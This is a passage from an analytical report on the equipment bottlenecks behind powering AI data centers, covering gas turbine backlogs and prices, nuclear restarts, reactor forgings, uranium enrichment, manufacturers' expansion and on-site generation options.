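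*Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects a long boom, while *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* (Industrial Info Resources) describes some cooling at GE Vernova. Waits for small and mid-sized turbines could plausibly fall in 2027, but an early fall seems less likely for the largest machines. GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 in July, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), and Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery as late as 2034.

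### The price of a turbine and the price of a plant

The price of a gas turbine is only part of the cost of a power plant, which also includes the generator, steam equipment, transformers, land and labor. News reports often confuse the two. Wood Mackenzie expects the turbine alone to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, up 195 percent since 2019, which implies a 2019 price of about $203. It estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle project. At $600 per kilowatt for the turbine, the whole plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

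Noble writes that average "gas turbine prices" rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. His figures almost certainly describe complete plants, because they match the cost of a plant and are up to five times Wood Mackenzie's price for a turbine. NextEra Energy, a large American power company, reported that the cost of a new gas plant tripled between 2022 and 2025, according to pv magazine. COMPRESSORtech2 reports an earlier Wood Mackenzie forecast that plants would cost $2,800 per kilowatt by 2028.

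*Prices of turbines and whole plants, in dollars per kilowatt*

| What the price covers | Source | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | Calculated from Wood Mackenzie | 2019 | About 203 |
| Turbine | Wood Mackenzie | End of 2027, forecast | 600 |
| Plant | pv magazine, from NextEra | 2022 | 785 |
| Plant | pv magazine, from NextEra | March 2025 | 2,400 |
| "Gas turbine", probably a plant | Noble | March 2026 | About 3,000 |
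| Combined-cycle plant | COMPRESSORtech2 | 2028, forecast | Up to 2,800 |

Turbines account for only part of the increase in plant costs. Wood Mackenzie puts the total rise in turbine prices from 2019 to 2027 at about $400 per kilowatt, a quarter of the $1,615 increase that NextEra reported for plants. Most of the rest presumably comes from labor, construction and other equipment. NextEra also sells solar power and batteries, which look better when gas plants are expensive, but an S&P Global analyst quoted in POWER Magazine's *The Frog Is Dead* also says the cost of a combined-cycle plant has at least doubled.

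Small turbines generally cost more per kilowatt than large ones, so the $600 average is only a rough guide to the price of any particular machine. Price matters less to an AI developer than to a utility, because the chips in a data center cost many times more than its power plant and generate no revenue until they have electricity.

### Which turbines data centers compete for

EPRI's experts say that data centers usually compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, not for the largest ones. Utilities use these smaller turbines in plants that run when demand peaks. Seventy percent of the turbines ordered in 2025 were under 100 MW, according to Noble. The advanced H and J classes made up 14 percent of the units but more than half of the capacity. Noble put the advanced classes at 22 percent of units in his interview with Utility Dive, probably because he was counting machines of 200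 MW or more.

Mid-sized turbines suit a campus that opens in stages, and they make backup cheaper. A campus that needs 600 MW even when one turbine is out of service could install nine 78 MW turbines, totaling 702 MW. With 400 MW turbines, it would need three, totaling 1,200 MW, and half of that capacity would be spare. An example of the mid-sized approach is Ansaldo's first American order in more than 30 years, for eight 78 MW turbines for a Texas project that will power data centers.

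Data centers also add to demand for the largest turbines, often through a utility. Utility Dive reports that Entergy Louisiana plans seven combined-cycle plants totaling 5.2 GW to supply Meta's Hyperion campus. Some developers buy them directly. Wood Mackenzie estimates that SB Energy's 9.2 GW project at Portsmouth, Ohio, could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines.

Manufacturers' figures for the data center share of turbine orders are hard to interpret because some utilities buy turbines to power data centers. In July 2026, GE Vernova attributed about 20 percent of its contracted capacity to data centers and the rest to traditional power customers. If it counts a utility like Entergy as a traditional customer, the share of turbines that will power data centers is higher than 20 percent.

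## Reactor components and nuclear fuel

Several AI companies have signed contracts for nuclear power, which avoids the wait for a gas turbine but has other supply problems. A closed reactor mainly needs repairs and regulatory approval to restart. A large new reactor needs steel forgings that only a few plants in the world can make, and many smaller designs need a type of uranium fuel that is barely available commercially. Restarts could add about 2.25 GW to the US grid before 2030, but new reactors will add very little by then.

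### Restarting closed reactors

A closed reactor already has its pressure vessel, containment building and grid connection lines. Palisades, an 805 MW plant in Michigan, is the furthest along toward a restart. Holtec International took it over in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. By November 30, 2026, workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and bolted the vessel head back on, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). They still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

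Holtec originally planned to generate power at the Palisades nuclear plant in the fall of 2025. Setbacks since then include cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes and a fuel assembly that tipped by 30 degrees during loading, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Holtec also refurbished the turbine and generator and replaced fittings that pass through the vessel head, according to Holtec International's *Palisades’ Methodical March Toward Restart Reaches a Major Milestone* (2026). In October the energy secretary said the plant could restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026), but it did not restart by then. Holtec has a contract to deliver power by March 1, 2027, so early 2027 is the earliest credible date.

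Two rural cooperatives will buy all of the electricity from the Palisades nuclear reactor, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026), although Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* counts it as an AI project. The other two reactors being restarted have AI customers.

Microsoft has a 20-year contract with the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1. In September 2026 Crane's owner, Constellation, said the restart was ahead of schedule and would return 835 MW to the grid in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still had to rule on changes to the license. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal energy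 regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid rights from another of its plants to Crane, which needs such rights to deliver its power.

Google will buy over 90 percent of the output of Duane Arnold, a 615 MW nuclear plant in Iowa that closed after a windstorm in 2020. The NRC expects to issue its decisions by January 2028, and the owner, NextEra Energy, aims to restart the plant in early 2029, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports that a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion completed the financing in September 2026. Few other closed American reactors are intact enough to restart.

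### Forging a pressure vessel

The pressure vessel holds the fuel and the water that cools it. In the most common type of reactor, the water is kept at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel for an AP1000, Westinghouse's 1.1 GW design, weighs about 360 metric tons. Operators have to inspect the vessel's welds throughout the plant's life, so designers prefer to build it from a few huge pieces rather than many small ones.

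A steelworks pours the molten steel under vacuum to remove hydrogen, which could crack the metal later. As the ingot cools, impurities collect at the top and bottom, and workers cut those ends off. Much of the steel never reaches the reactor. In an example from *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (1986), a 238-ton flange required a 570-ton ingot.

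A hydraulic press then works the reheated ingot, as it does for a turbine disc. To make a ring for the vessel wall, workers punch a hole through the middle and press the steel against a thick bar, turning the ring a little each time. Domed ends start as flat plates. For the bottom of a Turkish reactor vessel, a forge heated an 80-ton plate for six hours at up to 1,020 degrees Celsius and shaped it on a 10,000-ton press, according to World Nuclear News' *Large forging made for Akkuyu 3*.

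After the rings and ends are heat-treated and machined, welders join them and line the inside with stainless steel to prevent corrosion. Inspectors check the welds with ultrasound and X-rays, and technicians test the vessel by filling it with water at well above its working pressure. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries once needed three years to make a vessel and set out to cut that to two, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*.

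*Forges for very large reactor parts, from the World Nuclear Association's list*

| Country | Company | Largest press (tons of force) | Largest ingot (tons) | Vessel sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan Steel Works | 14,000 | 650 | 12 |
| South Korea | Doosan | 17,000 | 540 | About 5 |
| China | China First Heavy Industries | 15,000 | 715 | 5 |
| China | Shanghai Electric | 16,500 | 600 | 6 |
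| China | China Erzhong | 16,000 | 650 | 5 |
| Russia | OMZ Izhora | 15,000 | 600 | At least 4 |
| France | Framatome | 11,300 | 500 | – |
| Germany | Saarschmiede | 12,000 | 370 | – |
| United States | ATI | 15,000 | 175 | – |

Many of these figures date from around 2010, and adding up the last column would exaggerate the total. The three Chinese companies appear to make 16 sets a year, but the World Nuclear Association puts China's total at about ten, probably because several companies work on the same set.

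The capacity open to American buyers is much smaller. Using a model released in April 2026, the Nuclear Scaling Initiative estimated that there is enough for zero to two large US reactors a year, according to Bain's *A Clear Path for the New Nuclear Supply Chain*. The model counts only suppliers in the United States and allied countries, and other customers have presumably reserved many of those suppliers' production slots. Even at two a year, vessels for ten reactors would take five years.

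As of May 2026, no US plant could make the largest forgings for the AP1000 reactor, according to S&P Global. Westinghouse says these parts need a 15,000-ton press that can take 350-ton ingots. ATI, formerly Allegheny Technologies, has a US press that strong, but its ingots are only half the required size. An American forge would therefore need a larger steel-melting shop as well as a press.

Forges have expanded quickly before. Saarschmiede installed its press in two years and said it could handle every AP1000 part and, after further expansion, produce four to six sets a year, according to World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market*. Japan Steel Works spent about $850 million to triple its nuclear capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain*. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the company expected orders to fill only 70 percent of the larger plant.

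### Steam generators, pumps and control-rod drives

In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The manufacturer drills a hole for each tube end in a thick forged plate, then inserts, welds and tests the tubes. A leak would let radioactive water into the steam, which is why the cracks at Palisades took so much work. In 2009, Japan Steel Works was the only company that could forge three of the AP1000's steam generator parts. Bain still lists vessels, steam generators and turbine generators as items that buyers must order well before their final investment decision.

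Coolant pumps push water through the reactor. An AP1000 has four, with motors sealed inside the pressurized system so that there is no shaft seal to leak. Britain's Sheffield Forgemasters has supplied the pump casings worldwide. The pumps were a new design, and faults during testing helped delay the first AP1000, at Sanmen in China. It reached the grid in 2018, more than four years late.

Control-rod drives sit on top of the vessel. In most designs of this type, electromagnets hold up neutron-absorbing rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction if the power fails. The drive housings must withstand the reactor's full pressure. A subsidiary of Shanghai Electric can make ten sets of drives a year, but most published capacity figures for pumps and drives are Chinese and don't indicate how many an American buyer could get.

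### How certification narrows the list of suppliers

Makers of safety-related parts need a nuclear quality program. The main American standard, NQA-1, covers how a company controls and records its work. Makers of pressure-holding parts usually also need the N-stamp, an accreditation from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A certified company must be able to trace each piece of steel to its original melt and each weld to the person who made it.

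A factory with the right machines may still be unable to sell to a nuclear project. In October 2026, Westinghouse placed orders with four Polish steel fabricators for reactor building modules, but the fabricators will get the full work only after they obtain NQA-1 certification and build satisfactory trial pieces (Westinghouse, 2026). Experienced nuclear manufacturers face similar tests. BWXT must first make demonstration pieces in Ontario for AP1000 steam generators and in Pennsylvania for the structures inside the reactor vessel.

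Certification can spread quickly when there are orders. China had six manufacturers with N-stamps at the end of 2009 and 26 by October 2011. American suppliers have had few orders to justify the expense of certification.

The rules also depend on employees who are willing to report bad parts. The NRC found that staff in the quality assurance and supply chain departments at Palisades might stay silent for fear of retaliation, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). Holtec has brought in independent evaluators, who will report in January 2027.

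### What delayed Vogtle

Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first AP1000s in the United States. Builders poured the first concrete in 2013 and expected to finish in 2017 and 2018. The units reached the grid in 2023 and 2024, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

A photograph in World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) shows that crews installed the pressure vessel for Vogtle unit 3 in 2016, about seven years before the unit produced power, so the vessel did not cause the delay. Bain finds that concrete and structural steel around reactors have historically caused expensive delays because crews had to redo faulty work, not because materials were short. It cites Vogtle as a case where a lack of a few craft skills disrupted the critical path.

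Factory-made parts still caused problems. A plant in Louisiana delivered steel building modules late and with defects, partly because engineers were still finishing the design. An Energy Department official argues in The Lion's *Trump admin loaning $17.5 billion* that a second project can avoid some of these problems by repeating the same design. But it also needs workers with the right skills. Bain expects construction of planned US reactors to require more than 30,000 workers a year at its peak, and data centers compete for the same electricians.

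### Ordering parts before the final decision

In June 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) offered conditional loans of $17.5 billion to buy long-lead parts for ten AP1000s at five sites. Westinghouse and a partner company must together commit $1 billion to each site before they can borrow. If they spent all of this money on parts, the equipment would cost about $2,000 per kilowatt, as much as some complete gas plants.

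The department says the loans could bring the reactors forward by up to three years. That is doubtful for the first few, because site work is likely to take longer than making a vessel. At Vogtle, crews needed the vessel about three years after the first concrete was poured, so a vessel that takes three years to make could be ordered on the day of the pour and arrive just in time, if the forge had an open slot. Early orders should help the later reactors more, since their vessels could otherwise be delayed for years while the forge makes the first ones.

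Poland is further along with its orders. According to Westinghouse, Poland's state nuclear company had it begin procuring six major components for an AP1000 reactor in October 2026, before the construction contract was signed. This stage covers documents, supplier contracts and orders for raw materials, but finished parts will require a later order. In November the Polish company signed a letter of intent to extend the early procurement, according to World Nuclear News' *Partners prepare to procure next batch of equipment for Polish plant* (2026).

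The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse places conditional AP1000 orders in Poland* reports that, even with these early orders, Poland plans to pour concrete in late 2028 and start its three reactors in 2036, 2037 and 2038. The US aims to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If a US reactor begun in 2029 took as long as Poland's first, it would produce power in about 2036.

### Small and advanced reactors

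Seven small reactor designs achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). These were physics tests and did not supply electricity. Antares, whose reactor was among the first, has already taken it apart to make way for another. It plans to run the new reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

An AI campus that needs 1 GW would require 1,000 of Radiant's 1 MW reactors or 50 of Last Energy's 20 MW commercial reactors. The Energy Department authorized most of the tests, but commercial plants need approval from the NRC. In November 2026 the NRC issued guidance to speed up reviews of designs that the department has already authorized (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026).

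AI companies have also signed agreements for larger advanced reactors, but most of these are planned for 2030 or later. In August 2025, Google, Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority announced a 50 MW plant planned for 2030. Meta's January 2026 agreement with TerraPower gave 2032 as the earliest date for its first reactors, and its agreement with Oklo gave 2030. Amazon is backing X-energy reactors planned for the 2030s. These dates are the developers' targets, and none of the developers has yet run its design commercially. In September 2026, the contractor Bechtel stepped away from its TerraPower project, according to World Nuclear News.

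More of the world's forges can make small reactor vessels than large ones, but a developer needs more small vessels for the same power. EPRI says that American and Canadian plants can make smaller forgings but will struggle as orders grow. It also says manufacturers are not ready to build the large factory-made modules that most advanced reactor designs rely on.

### Uranium fuel

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Conversion plants turn mined uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment plants then spin the gas in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel contains up to 5 percent, and the industry measures the effort of reaching that level in separative work units (SWU):

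SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln[(1 − x)/x]

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftover uranium and feed, and p, t and f are the fraction of uranium-235 in each. If the leftover uranium contains 0.25 percent uranium-235, making a kilogram of fuel enriched to 4.5 percent takes 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.9 separative work units (SWU). An AP1000 reactor uses roughly 23 tons of fuel a year, which takes about 160,000 SWU to enrich.

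American reactors need about 15 million separative work units (SWU) of uranium enrichment a year. The country's only large commercial enrichment plant, owned by Urenco in New Mexico, can supply about 5 million SWU, and its current expansion adds around 0.7 million. Utilities import the rest. Russia supplied nearly 26 percent of the enriched uranium for US reactors in 2025, according to WMUK, or about 3.9 million SWU if total demand was 15 million. The United States also has only one conversion plant, in Illinois, which reopened in 2023 after a long shutdown.

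A 2024 law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium. Until January 1, 2028, the Energy Department can grant waivers if a buyer has no workable alternative or the import is in the national interest. After that, American utilities will need other suppliers. Orano plans to start operating new capacity in France from 2028. Fuel companies are coordinating their plans under a Defense Production Act agreement. The three restarts need only about 330,000 SWU a year, around 2 percent of US demand, so a fuel shortage is unlikely to stop them.

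Fuel is a more serious obstacle for many advanced reactors, which use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) containing 5 to 20 percent uranium-235. Producing a kilogram at 19.75 percent takes about 41 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, or six times as much as a kilogram of ordinary fuel. About five-sixths of that work goes into reaching 4.5 percent, a typical level for ordinary fuel, so HALEU production also competes for ordinary enrichment capacity.

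Russia was the only commercial HALEU supplier when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and TerraPower delayed its first plant by at least two years as a result. The American company Centrus built a demonstration line in Ohio that can make about 900 kilograms a year. At that rate, a ten-ton core would take 11 years. The Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment capacity in January 2026, but the plants will take years to build. The Nuclear Scaling Initiative recommends starting with the AP1000 and two small reactors, the SMR-300 and BWRX-300, partly because all three can run on ordinary fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NSI report addresses supply chain bottlenecks*.

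### How much can arrive before 2030

The three restarts will add 2.255 GW if they all keep to their schedules. By comparison, EPRI counted 43 GW of gas turbines in US orders in 2025 alone. Small reactors might add tens of megawatts. Owners can also raise the output of each running reactor by a few percent, which could add more than the small reactors. Contracts for the existing output of running plants add no new supply.

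If Duane Arnold's restart slips by about 16 months, as Palisades has, it will miss 2030. The remaining restarts would then total 1,640 MW, and only Crane would have an AI company as its main customer. Crane's 835 MW is about 70 percent of what the Abilene campus needs.

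## Order queues and why manufacturers expand slowly

New reactors will add little power before 2030, so most AI developers who want their own power plant need gas turbines. The three big turbine makers have already sold most of their output until about 2030, and customers now pay to reserve a place in the queue. All three are expanding, mainly by increasing output at their existing factories.

### How buyers hold a place

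A buyer can pay a manufacturer to reserve a slot in its production schedule, then later sign a firm order or give up the slot. The practice began in the United States a few years ago, when technology companies started buying generating equipment for data centers, and has spread to Europe and the Middle East. In June 2026, Siemens Energy executives said that customers pay 10 to 15 percent of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, and that more than 90 percent of reservations become contracts, according to The Insider, which cites Bloomberg. At Wood Mackenzie's forecast price of $600 per kilowatt, turbines for a 1 GW plant would cost $600 million, so the fee would be $60 million to $90 million. Some fees reach 20 percent of the order, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA) told pv magazine.

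Buyers may have to pay before they know whether they will build. Germany planned to start auctions in September for 9 GW of new gas plants, and Siemens Energy was already talking to several potential bidders. A bidder that reserves a slot before the result may pay for one it never uses, but waiting risks a later delivery date.

Some transformer buyers reserve a place in the queue with framework contracts, which commit them to buying a certain volume over several years but leave design details for later. These contracts are fairly safe for a large utility, because it can often use a transformer at another substation if the first no longer needs it. They are riskier for a developer with a single campus, which has no other site for a surplus transformer.

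Turbine buyers keep paying after they sign a firm order, long before delivery. GE Vernova has a contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank to supply just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the contract's value, although shipments will not pick up until 2028 and 2029, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*.

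### Estimating the wait

The rough rule for a new customer's wait is:

waiting time ≈ backlog / annual output

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova (2026) had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, of which 53 GW was firm orders and 63 GW was reservations. Reservations also lengthen the wait for new customers, who can't take reserved slots. The company expected its annual output to reach 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

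*The queue rule applied to GE Vernova*

| Date | Under contract (GW) | Output assumed (GW a year) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 116 | 20, the rate planned for late 2026 | 5.8 |
| Mid-2026 | 116 | 30, the plan for 2030 | 3.9 |
| Mid-2026 | 116 | 12, four times second-quarter shipments | 9.7 |
| End of September 2026 | 122 | 20 | 6.1 |
| End of 2027, company target | 150 | 30 | 5.0 |

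The wait of nearly ten years is calculated from a single weak quarter, in which GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW. Large turbines ship in uneven batches, and in January the company had expected to ship a "high teens" number of gigawatts over the year, according to the earnings call transcript published by MarketBeat (2026). Siemens Energy, by contrast, shipped 6 GW in the same quarter, which would imply a wait of four years for the 95 GW it had under contract. The wait is longer, about six years, at the 15 to 16 GW it expected to ship in the full year.

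A better estimate for GE Vernova assumes that output rises on schedule. If the company ships 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in each of the next two years and 30 GW in 2030, it will deliver 108 GW by the end of 2030. The remaining 8 GW would take until about the spring of 2031. This closely matches the company's position in July, when it was mostly sold out through 2030 and taking reservations for 2031.

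GE Vernova's order queue had reached 122 GW by the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. The company had started the year with 83 GW and, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, had signed contracts for another 52 GW since January. If no one canceled, it must have shipped about 13 GW in nine months, a rate of about 17 GW a year.

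GE Vernova's total turbine capacity under contract grew by only 6 GW in the third quarter, after growing by 16 GW in the second. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that turbine orders had slowed. The slowdown may have been a matter of timing, because in early December chief executive Scott Strazik raised the forecast for fourth-quarter contracts from at least 13 GW to between 15 and 20 GW. He expects the company to have more than 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026 and at least 150 GW a year later.

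If GE Vernova reached its 150 GW target, it would be sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. A customer who signed at the end of 2027 would still wait about five years, despite the planned 50 percent increase in output. The target also implies slower sales. If GE Vernova ships about 20 GW in 2027, it needs roughly 40 GW of new contracts to get from 130 to 150 GW, compared with around 70 GW in 2026.

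The queue rule also works in dollars. Trench Group, the bushing maker that GE Vernova has agreed to buy, has a backlog of nearly $5 billion and yearly revenue of $1.4 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. That is about three and a half years of work. New bushings can arrive sooner, in about two years according to its chief executive, because some customers in the backlog don't want delivery until the 2030s.

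### Duplicate and speculative orders

Long waits encourage customers to order more than they need. If three companies compete to build the same 1 GW plant and each reserves turbines for it, manufacturers see 3 GW of demand. A buyer can also reserve production slots with two manufacturers and keep whichever comes first. Once waits shorten, customers drop the extra reservations, and the backlog can shrink much faster than factories could have filled the orders.

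Reservation fees discourage this. Requesting a grid connection costs far less, and the Texas queue is full of projects that will never be built. If GE Vernova's customers let a tenth of their reservations lapse, which is roughly the most to expect based on Siemens Energy's experience, the mid-2026 wait would fall from 5.8 years to 5.5. It would fall to 5.0 years if a quarter lapsed and to 2.7 if all of them did.

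Siemens Energy's conversion rate is reassuring, but it was recorded while demand was rising, and a signed contract doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be finished. GE Vernova's reservations also seem to last longer than six months. Its customers converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that pace, the 63 GW would take 19 months to convert, which gives customers more time to change their plans.

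A fee that deters an ordinary speculator may not deter an AI company. Suppose the fee is $75 million for 1 GW of turbines, and the buyer loses all of it if the project fails. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of building would still pay if getting the turbines on time were worth more than $750 million. That is little compared with the tens of billions of dollars a gigawatt data center costs.

Even a large, partly paid order can look uncertain, as SoftBank's contract shows. In November 2026, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its procurement plans for data center projects, including the one in Ohio. Strazik says that the Ohio project is going ahead and that nothing has changed for GE Vernova in the near term. If the order were canceled, the money GE Vernova has already collected would reduce its loss but would not provide work for the factory in later years.

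### The turbine bust after 2000

In the late 1990s, American power companies ordered turbines in bulk, often before they had a site or a customer for the electricity. Developers added roughly 200 GW of gas-fired capacity in the first half of the 2000s. Wholesale power prices fell, the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders pulled back from similar companies. Buyers canceled orders or resold unused turbines, and manufacturers had years of weak sales. POWER Magazine reports that Ansaldo ranks 2025, with more than 61 GW of sales, as the second-best year since 1980 for turbines for 60-hertz grids. The record year was probably during the earlier boom.

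Demand slumped again in the 2010s. General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, bought the energy business of the French company Alstom in 2015 and later took a $23 billion write-down on it. In 2017, Siemens estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large turbines a year, while demand was settling at about 110.

These losses explain much of manufacturers' caution about new factories, which take years to build and many more to repay their cost. Suppose an expansion costs $1 billion, takes two years to build and earns $200 million a year at full use. If the boom lasts ten years from the start of construction, the expansion earns $1.6 billion; if it lasts four, the expansion earns $400 million. If both outcomes are equally likely, average earnings are $1 billion, which only covers the cost, so a cautious board would wait.

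Demand from AI is especially hard to predict. In January 2025, turbine makers' shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said used 40 percent less energy per task, though the shares later recovered. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says data centers could add up to 20 GW a year to the American market for turbines above 10 MW. This uncertain demand could equal GE Vernova's entire current output.

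### What the three makers are adding

*Orders and expansion plans of the largest turbine makers*

| Maker | Under contract | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW in September 2026, including reservations | From 20 GW a year in late 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 95 GW in June 2026, including 26 GW of reservations | Mid-sized turbines from about 50 in fiscal 2025 to 100 in fiscal 2028; large ones from about 35 in fiscal 2026 to more than 50 in fiscal 2028 |
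| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 80 large turbines totaling 35 GW in June 2026 | At least 30% more shipments by fiscal 2028; possibly twice the fiscal 2024 level later |

Much of the added output will come from existing sites. GE Vernova had installed 325 production machines by July and expected to have nearly 400 by the end of the year. New machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output, and the company began training workers about a year before its latest increase. It expects to have 80 percent of the equipment for the 30 GW plan in place by the end of 2027, and says customers' down payments are funding the expansion.

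Mitsubishi used to assemble turbines in the order customers bought them, so it often had to switch between models. It now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row. Siemens Energy is trying to produce one or two extra turbines through robotics and better use of the shop floor. Changes like these cost less than a new factory and are easier to reverse, but output is still limited by how many castings and forgings suppliers can make.

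### Prudence or market power

Slow expansion can also be profitable in itself. Suppose a company sells 20 GW of turbines a year at $600 per kilowatt, with a profit of $120 per kilowatt. It could build 5 GW more a year, but the extra supply would lower the market price by 5 percent, or $30. The company would earn $450 million on the additional turbines and lose $600 million on its existing sales, leaving it $150 million worse off each year. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain the full $450 million. The three big turbine makers dominate the market, so each has reason to consider how its own expansion would affect the price.

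Their public statements fit this reading fairly well. Bruch told analysts in August, "We prioritize value over volume." Mitsubishi says it is selective about projects and, as its capacity grows, will not immediately seek twice as many orders. GE Vernova's new gas contracts in December cost 10 to 20 percent more than comparable ones a year earlier. The company expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50 percent above the 2025 average, though the increase may also reflect a different mix of turbines.

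GE Vernova has the money to expand. In October it doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, a purchase that adds no new capacity by itself. Strazik says the company needs no further investment to meet current demand, even though he expects that by the end of 2027 it will be sold out for the following five years.

But GE Vernova plans to increase output by half in four years, which a company determined to hold back supply would be unlikely to do. Holding back supply would also mean giving up service revenue, which Siemens Energy expects to be about €400 million over the life of each gigawatt it sells. In the example above, 5 GW of extra turbines would eventually bring in €2 billion of service revenue, and a 10 percent profit on that would more than cover the $150 million loss.

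Caution is probably a better explanation than market power for the slow start, since the manufacturers had recently been through a slump and could not know whether orders would last. It is less convincing now that customers pay for slots years ahead and help fund the expansion. The three companies can exercise market power without any agreement, because each can decide on its own that a long queue at high prices is safer than a short one. Smaller competitors such as Ansaldo will take years to change that.

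### Who gets the slots

Data centers account for about 25 percent of turbine demand at Siemens Energy and 20 percent at GE Vernova. Utilities and power companies make up about 60 percent of demand at Siemens Energy. The data center share is higher in the United States, where GE Vernova expected it to be about a third of its gas-power deals, according to Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025).

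Manufacturers consider more than price when they allocate production slots. Siemens Energy says it withheld some slots from data centers willing to pay more for faster delivery, because it didn't want to depend on one source of demand. Mitsubishi focuses on large turbines for its core American utility customers. A big utility that will buy turbines and service for decades is therefore in a strong position to get slots, even against a richer technology company.

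Small utilities are more exposed. Tuddenham reports Dvorkin's warning that data center companies could outbid them for transformers, and the same may be true of turbines. The timing of payments may hurt small utilities as much as the price. If a 50 MW turbine costs $1,000 per kilowatt, a utility must pay $5 million to $7.5 million up front to reserve it, perhaps before a regulator has agreed that customers should pay for the plant. An AI developer doesn't need that approval and loses far more by starting late than by forfeiting the fee.

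Buyers in poorer countries face the same problem on a larger scale. The IEEFA analyst says many Asian nations could not afford a $100 million fee on a $500 million order, and found that 35.9 GW of early-stage gas projects in Vietnam and the Philippines were unlikely to be running by 2030. The turbine shortage is one reason, and another is that the projects depend on expensive imported gas. Vietnam still has a place in the queue, as GE Vernova signed some new agreements there in late 2025.

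## How data center developers avoid the wait

Large gas turbines take about five years to arrive and a grid connection can take longer, so many AI developers are building on-site power plants out of smaller machines. Some campuses use this on-site generation as bridge power, running on their own plant until the utility connects them and then keeping it as backup. Others plan to stay off the grid for years. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* counts over 100 gas plants for data centers in October 2026. Many may never be built, but the capacity in operation had nearly doubled since June.

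Developers accept the extra expense because delay costs them more. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimate that AI computing brings in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Starting 200 MW of computing six months early would therefore add $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue. A gas plant of that size costs around $400 million, not counting spare units.

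### The substitutes

*Ways to power a data center without a large turbine. Sizes, prices and waits for gas equipment are from Pandey and colleagues; turbine and engine efficiencies are typical ratings.*

| Method | Unit size | Delivery | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Emissions on site | Supply limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% | CO2, nitrogen oxides | Turbine blades |
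| Rented truck-mounted turbines | 16–30 MW | Weeks, if available | Rental | 33–38% | Same, often with fewer controls | Size of rental fleets |
| Converted jet engines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | 36–42% | CO2, nitrogen oxides | Parts shared with aviation |
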